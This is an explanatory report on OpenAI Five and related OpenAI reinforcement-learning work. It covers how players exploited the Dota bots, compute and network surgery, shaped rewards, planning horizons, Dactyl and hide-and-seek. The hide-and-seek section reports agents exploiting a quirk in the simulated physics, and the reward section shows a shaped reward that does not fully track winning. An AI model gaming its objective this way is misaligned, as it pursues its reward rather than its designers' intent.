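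By the time it played professionals, OpenAI Five reacted only a little faster than a person in a laboratory test, where the person is waiting for a signal. A Dota player may be looking at another part of the map when an enemy appears, and has to notice the attack before deciding what to do. The program was never looking elsewhere, and its reaction time was the same whatever was happening in the game. All five of its heroes also had nearly the same information at the same moment, while human teammates have to tell each other what they have seen.

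How fast the program issued commands was probably less of an issue. In June 2018 it averaged 150 to 170 actions a minute, and it could not have exceeded 450 because it acted only on every fourth frame. Berner and colleagues argue that reaction time matters more than command speed in Dota because each player mostly controls one hero, whereas a StarCraft player commands a whole army.

OpenAI and Dotabuff disagreed about how much these advantages contributed to the wins. OpenAI wrote in July 2018 that it had seen no change in the program's play after slowing its reactions, because its strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. After the OG match, Dotabuff credited the win mostly to correct split-second decisions, such as which enemy all five heroes should attack and how long a hero could survive in a fight. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, about the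 match with the commentators, includes a similar remark that beating the program mechanically was impossible and that a team would have to surprise it. These views are partly compatible, because coordinated attacks require both teamwork and precise timing.

The version that lost at The International had the same kind of access to the game's data as the version that beat OG, and roughly the same reaction time, so these advantages alone were not enough to beat professionals. The biggest change was that the later version had eight times as much training. It might still have lost to OG without direct access to the data. The results show that OpenAI Five could beat professional teams under these conditions, but not that it understood strategy better than they did.

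### How visitors beat the 2017 bot

OpenAI had already seen how misleading a few good results against professionals could be. In August 2017, after losing all ten of his games to the one-on-one bot, Arteezy thought that another professional, Sumail, could work out how to beat it. The next day Sumail lost 6–0 and called it unbeatable, though he went 2–1 against the previous day's version. At the same tournament, OpenAI set the bot up for visitors and invited them to beat it by any means they could. They played over 1,000 games and found three methods that worked:

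- **Pulling creeps:** The player repeatedly got the bot's newly arrived creeps to chase him, until dozens of them were following him around the map. With its creeps gone, the bot slowly lost its tower.
- **Buying speed:** Two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, made the player much faster than the bot at the start. This allowed an early kill, and the player then had to use the lead to kill the bot once more.
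- **An early burst of damage:** Several highly ranked players killed the bot at the first level by landing three to five hits with a spell called raze in a short time. This took a lot of skill.

OpenAI did not publish how many games the visitors won, so we can't compare their success rate with later results. But pulling creeps and buying two items were simple enough for others to copy. Pajkatt had exposed a similar weakness with a magic wand.

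OpenAI could repair such gaps one at a time, as it did with the wand. When a tester kept beating an earlier version, OpenAI varied the training conditions more until the tester began to lose. It recognized that such fixes would not be enough for the five-player game, where the system would have to handle strange situations it had never seen. Ordinary matches are a poor test of that ability. The visitors succeeded by looking for anything that would confuse the bot, and they had many more attempts than Arteezy and Sumail, who were trying to win.

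### OpenAI Five Arena

In game theory, the exploitability of a fixed policy is how much an opponent who is free to look for weaknesses can gain against it. OpenAI tried to find out how exploitable OpenAI Five was by letting anyone play against it online in OpenAI Five Arena, which ran from the evening of April 18 to the end of April 21, 2019. The program did not learn from these games (WIN.gg, *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*), so a team that found a weakness could use it again.

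OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and 29 teams won the other 42. Some news reports gave a larger total of 42,729 games, most of which were separate cooperative games in which people played alongside the program.

The 99.4% includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, which OpenAI counted as wins. Some people left straight after choosing heroes, before play had begun. Berner and colleagues argue that most of them were losing or expected to lose, but a few probably left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, the figures are:

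7,257 − 3,140 = 4,117 games
4,117 − 42 = 4,075 wins
4,075 ÷ 4,117 = 99.0%

This raises the program's loss rate from one game in 173 to one in 98, which still makes it a very strong opponent. The correction is probably too large, because it removes many games that the human team was likely to lose.

GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that people first beat OpenAI Five after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in about 45 minutes. By April 20, OpenAI Five had won 1,923 games and lost 9, according to *OpenAI’s Dota 2 Video Game Bots Can Beat Top Players* (2019). It lost 0.47% of all its games and about 0.6% of those after the first 459. If the public was learning how to beat it, the effect on the overall results was small.

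One team won ten of the 42 games that OpenAI Five lost. The other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams each won three games in a row, which is slightly too many wins to fit these totals. The reports may have counted teams differently when players regrouped, since GamesBeat gives 115 individual winners, fewer than the 145 expected from 29 separate teams of five. GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win had won only 24% of their games, so most of them had not found a reliable way to beat OpenAI Five.

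The team with ten wins apparently had. ONE Esports describes its approach, which relied on avoiding the large fights that OpenAI Five was so good at:

1. The players spread out and attacked along different paths, a strategy known as split-pushing. When the program's heroes came for them, they left.
2. They killed the program's creeps before these could reach their base. In Dota, buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the program's heroes had trouble destroying the base.
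3. They used invisibility to escape ambushes, or to attack a building and get away. The program had not learned to deal with this well.
4. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the ancient was exposed, they could destroy it before the program's heroes came back to defend it.

Brockman similarly said that the winning teams exploited every weakness, slowly built up resources and never engaged Five "in a fair fight". He said that some of the weaknesses came from the few parts of the program that OpenAI had scripted by hand, but he thought Five could still have learned to deal with invisibility.

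ONE Esports reports that the ten wins came in a row. A team with an even chance in each game would win all ten in a given series about once in 1,000 tries, so this team almost certainly had a better than even chance against the program while using this strategy. A program can win 99.4% of its games and still be reliably beatable, because its win rate depends on who plays against it and how. The program had beaten the world champions, OG, five days before the Arena opened, but OG had only two games to look for a weakness.

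Brockman concluded that nobody had found "easy-to-execute exploits" of the kind that affect hand-programmed bots. The evidence, though limited, supports this. Players compared notes on Reddit and Discord throughout the event, but no trick spread that ordinary players could use. The people who won had an average matchmaking rating, the game's measure of skill, of 6,500, while OpenAI had put the 99th percentile at about 5,500 the year before. In this respect, OpenAI Five was a clear improvement on the 2017 bot, which visitors could beat by buying the right two items.

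Brockman also said that the result gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems robust and hard to subvert. Four days of public games are weak support for that. The teams played only 2.3 games each on average, so most barely had time to see how the program behaved, let alone develop and practice a plan. The search for weaknesses also depended entirely on what people thought to try. OpenAI did not report training a second program solely to beat OpenAI Five, a method that other researchers later used to find serious weaknesses in Go programs.

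OpenAI Five's small number of losses in the Arena can't show that it had few weaknesses, though one team's ten wins show that it had at least one. If OpenAI had kept the Arena open longer instead of closing it on schedule, the results would at least have shown whether other strong teams could learn to play like that one.

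## How much of the result came from self-play, and how much from scale and hand design?

Self-play supplied OpenAI Five's opponents and nearly all of its training data. But OpenAI also used an enormous amount of computing power and built a good deal of human knowledge about Dota into the system. OpenAI's experiments separate the effects of some of these factors, but it never reported a run with the same computing power and no self-play, which would have measured self-play's contribution directly.

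### Computing power and experience

Every version of OpenAI Five trained by self-play, so self-play alone can't explain why the August 2018 version lost to professionals and the April 2019 version beat them. OpenAI attributed the difference to training compute, of which the later version had eight times as much. The later version won 99.9% of its games against the earlier one.

OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work that a machine performing 10^15 operations per second gets through in a day. These are the published figures for the main versions, including Rerun, a second system that OpenAI trained after the OG match:

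| System | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|
| One-on-one bot, 2017 | 8 |
| OpenAI Five, June 6, 2018 | 11 |
| OpenAI Five, August 5, 2018 | 35 |
| OpenAI Five, April 13, 2019 | 770 ± 50 |
| Rerun, July 2019 | 150 ± 5 |

The 770 petaflop/s-days come to about 6.7 × 10^22 operations and cover only the work of adjusting the network. Berner and colleagues estimate that this work was roughly 30% of the cost of the run. Another 30% went on the GPUs that chose the heroes' actions, 30% on the processors that ran the games, and 10% on everything else. So OpenAI spent about twice as much on producing games as on learning from them.

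OpenAI Five played its 45,000 years of Dota in 180 days of training, or 250 years a day. Those days were spread over ten months because OpenAI sometimes had to restart or go back to an earlier version. A person who played eight hours a day for ten years would have a little over three years of playing time.

Human games could not easily have matched this amount of play. OpenAI had downloaded 5.8 million expert games by August 2017. At 45 minutes each, they amount to about 500 years of play, or roughly one-ninetieth of what OpenAI Five played. The million public matches a day that OpenAI reported in 2017 add up to about 86 years of play daily, a third of OpenAI Five's rate, but few of those games are at expert level.

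OpenAI had chosen Dota expecting to need new algorithms, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system sets subgoals for another. It concluded instead that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale." Irpan (2018), an outsider, was also surprised. The large number of possible actions had looked annoying but manageable to him, but the games had seemed long enough to require something besides PPO.

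The people on the project described the work similarly. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, an interview about the one-on-one bot, OpenAI's Szymon Sidor said that most of the job was engineering, scaling up algorithms the team had already implemented. The blog cto4ai quotes Brockman recalling that the team doubled the number of processor cores every week and watched the bot's rating climb.

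OpenAI changed much besides scale between August 2018 and April 2019, so comparing results from those two dates is not a clean test of scale. On August 26, three days after its last game at The International, OpenAI doubled the size of the network's memory layer, and the network grew from about 44 million parameters to 157 million. Over the following months, it gave the network new information, such as how long each status effect on a hero would last, and control over more actions.

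In the August version's final week, OpenAI doubted that it was good enough to win, so the engineers kept changing the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, hoping for a sudden improvement. They later called this frantic tuning "designing skyscrapers", after the shape it left on the graph, and decided that people under time pressure should not choose such settings.

### Surgery

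Changing a network's size or inputs normally means training a new one from scratch. This was impractical for OpenAI because it changed something important about every two weeks and Valve kept updating the game. OpenAI moved to a new version of Dota only eight days before the match with OG. It therefore developed a set of techniques, which it called surgery, to transfer a trained network to a new design without losing skill.

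The basic technique is to add new parts so that they have no effect at first. Suppose a unit in the network has two inputs, 3 and 1, with weights 2 and 4, so its output is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. The engineers add a third input, the time until a certain monster appears, which has the value 0.7. If they give it a random weight of 5, the output jumps to 13.5. Errors like this spread through the network, and the heroes play badly. The bad play then produces large updates that destroy what the network had learned. If the engineers instead set the new weight to 0, the output is still 10, and training will move the weight away from 0 if the new input is useful.

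New units inside the network got random weights on their inputs and zero weights on their outputs, so at first they had no effect on the rest of the network. This didn't work for the memory layer, whose output feeds back into itself, because zero weights would have made all the new units identical and training could never have made them differ. OpenAI gave these units small random weights instead, as large as it could without noticeably lowering the network's rating.

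OpenAI phased in changes to the game and to the available actions. Until December 2018, a hand-written script decided when to use buybacks. When OpenAI first gave the network control of buybacks, it used them less well than the script had, and the heroes began to adapt their whole strategy to games in which both teams misused buybacks. OpenAI therefore introduced the new rule in a small share of the training games and slowly raised that share to 100%. If the rating fell, OpenAI went back and raised the share more slowly.

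OpenAI performed more than twenty successful surgeries on the network. It roughly estimated that training from scratch each time would have taken 40 months instead of ten, assuming two months per restart. In that case, OpenAI would probably have made fewer changes. Surgery also had a drawback, which OpenAI found when it trained a fresh network for comparison.

### Rerun

Rerun started from random parameters and, from the first day, used the final versions of the game, the network and the training program. It trained from May 18 to July 12, 2019. These dates are from an appendix to the paper; the main text gives the end date as June 12, which doesn't fit the two months of training it also reports. Rerun used 512 GPUs for learning, 512 for choosing actions and 51,200 processors for running the games, near the lower end of what OpenAI Five had used.

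After 42 days, Rerun had a TrueSkill rating of 258, compared with 254 for the version that beat OG. When OpenAI stopped training it, Rerun was still improving and was winning over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, having used about a fifth as much compute as OpenAI Five.

Total compute doesn't explain well how good these systems were. If the system that lost at The International had an eighth of the training compute of the one that beat OG, it used about 100 petaflop/s-days. Rerun used only 50% more and was far stronger. Part of the gap is due to the test, since Rerun had trained throughout on the version of the game that OpenAI used to compare the systems. Most of the rest must come from the larger network, the better inputs and the settings that OpenAI had worked out along the way.

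OpenAI could not have saved money by starting with Rerun, because it needed the first run to work out the final design. Rerun also used more than four times the compute of the version that beat the commentators in August 2018. The results suggest that good design determined how much skill OpenAI got from its compute, but that it still needed a lot of compute.

The order in which OpenAI's engineers added parts of the game during the original run seems to have served as a useful curriculum, although they had not planned it as one. Rerun had trouble with the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, where anyone can pick it up. As the heroes began to use it, their rating dropped, and when OpenAI banned the item, the rating kept rising. The original run had not had this problem. Berner and colleagues suspect that this was because OpenAI had added the Rapier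 only after the heroes were sharing all their rewards, when it mattered less which of them held it.

### How efficiently the network learned

OpenAI also ran smaller experiments to find out how much its computing power helped. Each covered about a week of early training, at an eighth of Rerun's scale except when the experiment varied scale.

One set of runs varied the batch size, which is the amount of play used for each update. A batch eight times as large takes roughly eight times the computing power, because it needs more machines of every kind, and ideally it would make training eight times as fast. With a batch the size of Rerun's, the network reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast as with one an eighth as large, so it used about 3.2 times as much total computation.

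The larger batch still made sense for a team with a deadline, because Rerun might have taken five months instead of two with the smaller one. The benefit of large batches also grew with the rating, and a rating of 175 comes early in training, so less efficiency may have been lost later on. OpenAI did not adjust the learning rate for each batch size, which may have hurt some of the runs.

Tests with delayed and reused games showed that fresh data mattered more than the researchers had expected. To make the network reuse its data, they cut the number of machines running games but kept the same number of learning machines. In the most extreme run, with an eighth as many game machines, the network used each piece of data about six times on average. Its rating seems to have stalled below 75, worse than the hand-written bot's.

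OpenAI also tried the opposite, doubling the number of game machines. The optimizers then used each sample of play only 0.57 times on average, so much of it went unused, but from about the 5,000th version on, this run did better than all the others. The reason is that the optimizers picked samples at random, so having twice as much play to choose from made repeats rarer. At an average of one use per sample, independent picks would leave about 37% of samples unused and use about 26% more than once.

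Berner and colleagues acknowledge that a learning method is very wasteful if it improves when it discards half its experience. Self-play made this waste tolerable because the network could always play more games. PPO could make little direct use of the library of human games, since the current network had not made the decisions in them. OpenAI acknowledged that collecting so much experience can be impractical outside a game or simulation.

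### What OpenAI rewarded

The shaped reward was the largest piece of human knowledge in the system. Members of the team wrote it at the start of the project from their own familiarity with Dota, and made only minor changes afterwards. It had about twenty parts, including these:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks, a building inside the enemy base | 6 | Every hero on the team |
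| Destroying one of the outermost towers | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the team's courier | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |
| Striking the final blow on a creep | −0.16 | The hero who strikes it |

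The reward function includes penalties for kills because the gold and experience a hero gets from a kill already earn a large reward. The penalties bring the total down to what the designers thought a kill was worth. For a creep, the total comes to about 0.4.

A barracks seems to be worth more than winning the game, and so does 1,000 gold, which earns 6. But OpenAI shrank every reward except the one for winning as the game went on, multiplying it by

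0.6^(minutes played ÷ 10)

The reward for destroying a barracks is 2.2 after 20 minutes and 0.8 after 40, while the reward for a win is always 5. OpenAI reduced rewards like the one for barracks over the course of a game because heroes become so powerful late on that they collect far more reward of every kind, and the network would otherwise have learned mainly from the late game.

The reward for health contained a judgment about risk. If x is the fraction of its full health that a hero has left, OpenAI valued that health at

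(x + 1 − (1 − x)^4) ÷ 2

and multiplied changes in this value by 2. Full health has a value of 1 and half health a value of 0.72. A hero who drops from full health to half therefore loses 0.56, and one who drops from half to nothing loses 1.44. So the network did not have to find out from defeats alone that the last few points of health matter most.

The designers had loosely followed a method called potential-based shaping. In the strict form of the method, designers give every situation a score and reward only changes in that score. Going back and forth, such as losing health and then healing, therefore earns nothing overall, and the best strategy is provably the same as it would be without the extra reward. OpenAI's reward did not meet the conditions for this proof. For example, heroes kept the reward for gold after they had spent or lost the gold. A strategy could therefore earn a high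 reward without giving the team its best chance of winning.

An accidental discovery showed that the shaped reward did not fully track winning. A team member set 128 of the network's parameters, left over from an abandoned experiment, to zero. The altered network won about 55% of its games against the original, although random changes to the same parameters always made it worse. Berner and colleagues could not explain why zero was special. They think training had missed the improvement because the shaped reward was about the same with and without it.

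Smaller errors in the reward did surprisingly little harm. OpenAI reported in June 2018 that the system had been beating amateur teams despite a bug that heavily penalized heroes for reaching level 25.

### Training with only wins and losses

After the one-on-one bot's debut, Irpan (2017) guessed in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that OpenAI had used a shaped reward, which Irpan called one of the main ways to add knowledge about a task. Irpan thought training on wins and losses alone was barely possible. OpenAI tried it in both versions of the game, and it worked better than Irpan expected. The ratings below use a different scale for each version, so they can't be compared across versions.

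In the one-on-one game, the bot that learned only from wins and losses reached a rating of 70, which OpenAI described as semi-professional level. OpenAI's best bot with the shaped reward had reached 90. Without the shaped reward, training was about ten times slower, and progress stalled for a while in the middle.

In the five-player game, the network reached a rating of 155 with this sparse reward. The hand-written bot, which could beat beginners but not regular amateur players, was rated about 105, and the version that beat OG was rated 254. OpenAI's researchers were surprised that the sparse reward worked at all. The heroes played the opening poorly but had learned to coordinate their fights later in the game, which makes sense if the only reward comes at the end.

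The difference between 155 and 254 overstates how much the shaped reward contributed, because the sparse run was a small experiment and the OG version trained for months on many more machines. A run of the same size with the shaped reward is a fairer comparison, and it also learned much faster than the sparse run. But OpenAI had to give the sparse run a planning horizon of an hour instead of three minutes, so the reward was not the only difference between those two runs.

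Self-play with only a win-or-loss reward can teach a network a fair amount of Dota from scratch. Nobody knows whether it could have reached a professional level, or how much compute that would have taken. If using only this reward slowed Rerun's training tenfold, as it did in the one-on-one game, reaching the same result would take 1,500 petaflop/s-days, about twice what OpenAI Five used. The actual amount could be far higher, because a five-on-five game is longer and each win has more possible causes.

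### Decisions the network never made

Four parts of the game remained under the control of hand-written rules to the end:

- **Abilities:** As a hero gains levels, its player chooses which of its four abilities to improve. OpenAI Five followed a fixed order for each hero.
- **Shopping:** The program bought a fixed sequence of items for each hero and replaced healing items as the hero used them up, until a certain time in the game.
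- **Inventory:** A hero can carry nine items but use only six of them at once. A rule kept roughly the most valuable ones ready.
- **Courier:** A script decided when and where the courier carried items.

These rules covered decisions that human players think hard about. Good item choices depend on the enemy team and on how the game is going, and the program's fixed lists could not change with either. People at OpenAI had first written the lists for its hand-coded bot, and Berner and colleagues thank a well-known Dota guide writer for guides and item lists.

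OpenAI kept the scripted rules for practical reasons. It had started the network with a small set of actions and added more one at a time, and each addition took engineering work and could go wrong. Sometimes the network's first attempts at a new action went badly, so it quickly learned never to use the action and didn't find the rare situations in which it helped. After losing at The International, OpenAI listed removing the last scripts among the things it needed to do. It reached its goal without removing them, though it believed the network would have played better with full control.

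The scripts could have helped or hurt the final result. Dota has hundreds of items and most combinations are bad, so the scripts removed the need for a very large search early in training, but later they probably limited how well the network could play.

### Making the training games more varied

Self-play produces only the situations that the current network and its past versions get into. OpenAI widened the range by changing the games themselves.

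In March 2017, OpenAI's first Dota agent could beat other bots but became confused against humans. OpenAI responded by randomly varying the heroes' health, speed and starting level during training, and the agent started to beat people. Self-play probably didn't cause the early failure. The only agent in OpenAI's timeline for that month had trained against an opponent with hard-coded behavior. If that was the agent that humans confused, it may have struggled because it had trained against a single predictable opponent.

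OpenAI Five's training kept these variations and added others. For instance, the heroes started each game with slightly different amounts of gold, armor and strength.

The monster Roshan shows why self-play sometimes needed this help. Early in training, the heroes were too weak to kill Roshan and learned to avoid it. They kept avoiding it even after they became strong enough. Their opponents were copies that also avoided Roshan, so neither team ever lost a game because the other had killed it, and nothing pushed them to try again. OpenAI gave Roshan a random amount of health in each game, sometimes close to zero, so that the heroes could kill it by accident and discover the reward.

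Another variation was meant to stop the agents from moving as a group of five and fighting whatever they met, which brought quick gains but gave up the gold on the rest of the map. OpenAI randomly assigned each hero to certain paths and subtracted 0.15 from its reward for every second it spent elsewhere. The researchers later tested training without this rule and found that it had made little difference. They don't report similar tests for most of the other variations, so some of those may also have been unnecessary.

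If every hero had always bought the same items, the network would have been unprepared for people who bought others, as the one-on-one bot had been for Pajkatt's magic wand. During training, OpenAI therefore randomly removed some items from each hero's item list and added others based on how often human players buy them for that hero. Berner and colleagues call this "the only place in our system which relies on data from human games." The network was not trained on how people moved or fought. But OpenAI's claim to have used no human data needs this small exception, and human knowledge also entered through the rewards and the scripts.

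### The comparison OpenAI did not run

OpenAI varied the batch size, the age of the data, the reward, the number of heroes and several other settings, but the network played against itself in every run. To measure what self-play added, OpenAI would have had to change only the opponents and keep the network, the reward and the computing power the same.

The simplest replacement for self-play would have been a fixed opponent such as the hand-written bot. OpenAI's small test runs passed the bot's rating of 105 within about a week. After that, a network training only against the bot would probably have won nearly every game. It could still have learned to collect gold faster, because the shaped reward pays for gold, but training would not have penalized plans that fail against good players. In 2018 no program could play Dota at a professional level, and professionals could not have played 45,000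 years of games. Self-play was the only available source of strong opponents in that quantity, so OpenAI Five very likely could not have beaten OG without it.

Starting from human games is harder to rule out as an alternative. A network could have first learned to imitate expert games and then improved by reinforcement learning. DeepMind did something like this at the same time with AlphaStar, which reached a professional level in StarCraft II with about as much computing power. AlphaStar used statistics from human games to guide decisions such as what to build, while OpenAI used scripts for such decisions. AlphaStar also trained against a league of different agents, some trained to beat particular others. Because the games differ, the two results don't show which method was better.

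Tesauro compared self-play with learning from expert games in backgammon. OpenAI had enough expert games to do the same for Dota, at least on the scale of its week-long experiments. It published no such comparison, so we can't tell from the Dota results how much time, if any, OpenAI Five lost or gained by starting from random play.

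## What did the Dota result show about general capability?

OpenAI's training method worked on problems quite unlike Dota 2, but the network it produced could only play Dota. Its inputs were measurements from the game and its outputs were game commands, so nobody could try it on another task without rebuilding part of it. People who called OpenAI Five a step toward general AI could have meant any of three claims, which need different evidence: that the method was general, that the trained network was general, or that the network had learned something of wider importance, such as planning far ahead.

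### Planning ahead

In June 2018, OpenAI wrote that its results indicated that reinforcement learning "can yield long-term planning" without fundamental advances. One reason was the program's choice of objectives. The commentator Blitz judged it about average at landing the final blow on creeps, which earns gold immediately. But it often gave up its own safest path on the map to take control of the enemy's, a strategy Blitz had learned only after eight years of play. This suggests long-term planning, but the heroes received shaped reward directly for destroying towers, so they could have learned to group together and take ground without planning much beyond the next few fights.

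OpenAI later tested the value of looking further ahead. Berner and colleagues convert γ, the factor that discounts later rewards, into a length of time called the horizon:

H = T ÷ (1 − γ)

Here T is the game time between actions, 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon is 0.133 ÷ 0.0007 = 190 seconds. The paper's figure is 180 seconds, probably because 0.9993 is rounded (0.99926 gives 180). A reward one horizon away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The half-lives OpenAI published in 2018 are about 0.69 times the horizon, so a half-life of five minutes means a horizon of a little over seven minutes. In the original tests of PPO, the longest half-life was half a second.

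The researchers took a skilled network trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training copies of it with different horizons, keeping one at 180 seconds for comparison. They then measured how often each copy beat the original network. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains became smaller. In training, a reward six minutes away counts for 14% of its full value with a horizon of 180 seconds and 61% with a horizon of 12 minutes.

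OpenAI Five's training method could learn from consequences that came many minutes after an action, which many researchers had doubted. The network chose each action directly from what it could observe and remember, rather than working through possible future moves as a chess program does. It could learn to defend a tower without representing the steps by which losing the tower leads to defeat.

The longest horizons may not have mattered much for the final result. OpenAI Five's horizon grew from one minute to 14 during training, but Rerun, the second system, never used a horizon longer than six minutes and still beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. The network also didn't directly control some of the decisions with the longest-lasting effects in Dota, such as which heroes to pick and which items to buy.

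### What the network could predict

Berner and colleagues also looked for signs of plans inside the network. They wanted to know whether a hero near a tower was planning to destroy it or just doing as much damage as possible over the next few seconds. They attached small additional networks to the output of the memory layer and trained them to predict whether the team would win, how each hero would rank in wealth within its team at the end of the game, and whether a hero would soon help to destroy each enemy building.

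Most of the 34-second fragments of play used in training ended before the outcome was known. For those, the researchers used the prediction at the end of the fragment as the target for the rest of it, so information from the end of the game gradually reached the predictions for earlier moments. Training the building predictors did not change the main network, so the information they used must already have been in its memory.

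In the first game against OG, the predictions often matched what the heroes did next. When all five heroes were going to attack a building, the predictions for all five usually rose. In a few cases they stayed low for one or two heroes, and the replay showed those heroes busy elsewhere. Once, the heroes Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden attacked a tower at the bottom of the map, and the predictions that they would help destroy it rose. OG's heroes then chased them away, and the predictions fell to zero. Creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later.

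The estimates of who would win also improved with training. The researchers had successive versions of Rerun evaluate the same game, and even an early, weak version could identify good situations to some extent. Later versions' estimates closely matched OpenAI Five's, although the two had trained on separate sets of games.

These results show that the network's memory held information about the near future. They are weaker evidence of intentions, because a hero's position and health may be enough to predict, without any planning, whether it will help destroy a nearby tower. The researchers did not test whether altering this information would have changed what the heroes did. They also gave no overall accuracy figures for the building predictions, which aren't true probabilities because they give later events less weight.

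### New heroes

Learning a new hero in Dota is a modest test of whether the trained network was general. A player who knows the map, the items and how fights work should need much less time to learn a new hero than to learn the whole game.

OpenAI's two results on larger hero pools seem to conflict. Training with 80 heroes barely slowed the small test runs, but the full system reached only about the 95th percentile with the heroes OpenAI added to expand its pool to 25. One reason for the difference is that Berner and colleagues, to compare the small runs fairly, had every network play its test games with the same five heroes. The result therefore shows that learning about 75 other heroes did little to slow the learning of those five, but it doesn't show how well the network played the other 75.

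The attempt with 25 heroes depended on how well the network played the new ones. OpenAI suggested that the network might have been too small, that the system for matching opponents might not have suited a larger pool, or that the new heroes needed more time to catch up. The last suggestion would help explain both results. In the small runs, the network learned all the heroes from the beginning, so they improved together. In the full system, the new heroes had to compete alongside heroes the network already played at close to a professional level.

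The 95th percentile is still a high standard, and the network probably reached it faster than a new one would have. But OpenAI published no comparison with a new network, so we can't tell how much the network's earlier experience helped. OpenAI also didn't report how the network played with a hero it had never used in training, which would have been the most direct test.

Some evidence suggests that the network could cope with smaller changes. When Valve released a new version of Dota, the old network usually played it well enough to adapt smoothly with further training. It could also play alongside human teammates, although it had trained only with copies of itself. But its skill was uneven even among the 17 heroes it had trained on. It rated the hero Earthshaker much lower than human players do, because it had trouble with the geometry of one of the hero's abilities.

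### The same software on a robot hand

There is better evidence that the method was general. OpenAI built its training software, Rapid, to work with many environments, and used it for a robotics project while the Dota work was still under way. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) describes the resulting system, Dactyl, which controlled a human-like robot hand. Its task was to turn a block in the palm to a requested orientation.

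Dactyl trained entirely in simulation and used the same version of PPO and the same training code as OpenAI Five. It collected about 100 years of experience in 50 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs, a small fraction of what the Dota project used. Because the simulation was only a rough copy of the real hand, OpenAI randomly varied its friction and other physical properties, much as it had varied the heroes' health and speed in Dota. It then ran the network on the physical robot without any further training. The hand typically completed 13 rotations before it dropped the block or ran out of time if the network had trained with this variation, and typically completed none if it had trained without it.

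Dactyl is impressive support for the training software, but it used nothing the Dota network had learned. OpenAI trained it from scratch, with a different network design and different settings, and trained another new network when it replaced the block with an eight-sided prism. The hand also had no opponent, so Dactyl is evidence for large-scale reinforcement learning in varied simulations, not for self-play.

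In 2019, OpenAI reported that the project's robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube 60% of the time, and 20% of the time from the hardest starting positions. A standard algorithm chose the moves, and the network controlled the hand's fingers to carry them out.

In the final Dota paper, Berner and colleagues hypothesize that the method would work in "any zero-sum two-team continuous environment", provided that computers can run a huge number of copies at once. The robot hand shows that the same tools can also work without two teams. But one game is weak evidence for a claim about every such environment. Dota has many intermediate results that OpenAI could reward, such as gold and towers, and experts' knowledge of the game went into the scripts. A contest without such intermediate results or expert knowledge might be much harder to learn.

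Needing a simulator is also a serious restriction. A company can't accurately simulate hundreds of thousands of copies of a hospital or a negotiation, and learning from the real thing would take far too long.

### Do skills from self-play carry over to other tasks?

OpenAI never tested the Dota network on another task, but it did test agents from two smaller self-play projects. The simpler test used the simulated sumo wrestlers that Bansal and colleagues had trained in 2017. They removed one wrestler's opponent and applied strong wind to the wrestler. It had never experienced wind and received zeros in place of the usual information about its opponent. For comparison, they did the same to an agent that had learned to walk without an opponent. The table shows the average number of steps before each agent fell or left the ring, over 200 trials of at most 500 steps.

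| Strength of wind | Sumo wrestler | Walking agent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 300 | 327 | 139 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 500 | 181 | 103 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

The wrestler lasted about twice as long as the walking agent in the weakest wind, but only 29% longer in the strongest. In a talk the following year, Ilya Sutskever presented this as an example of transfer learning, in which an agent uses what it learned on one task to do better on another. He explained that the wrestler was "already used to someone pushing on it", according to *Ilya Sutskever’s Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018* (Hart, 2018). This also limits what the result can tell us, because wind is a lot like an opponent's push and nobody had pushed the walking agent during its training. An agent trained alone against random pushes might have done just as well as the wrestler, or better.

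Sutskever said he had hoped to go further by training robots through self-play and then fine-tuning them on some useful task. He acknowledged that nobody had done this yet. OpenAI tried something close to it in 2019, though in simulation. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that learned to play hide-and-seek with Rapid, PPO and self-play. The hiders earned 1 point at each step if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the opposite. The agents received no direct reward for using the boxes and ramps in the play area.

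The agents nevertheless learned to use them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away first. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, which relied on a quirk of the simulated physics. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes too. This is one of the clearest examples of self-play producing skills the designers had not asked for.

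The researchers then fine-tuned the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared these agents with untrained ones and with others that had learned to explore through rewards for reaching situations they had rarely seen before.

| Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
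| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Predict how many boxes went left or right behind a wall | Slightly worse than exploration |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as no previous training, but slower to learn |

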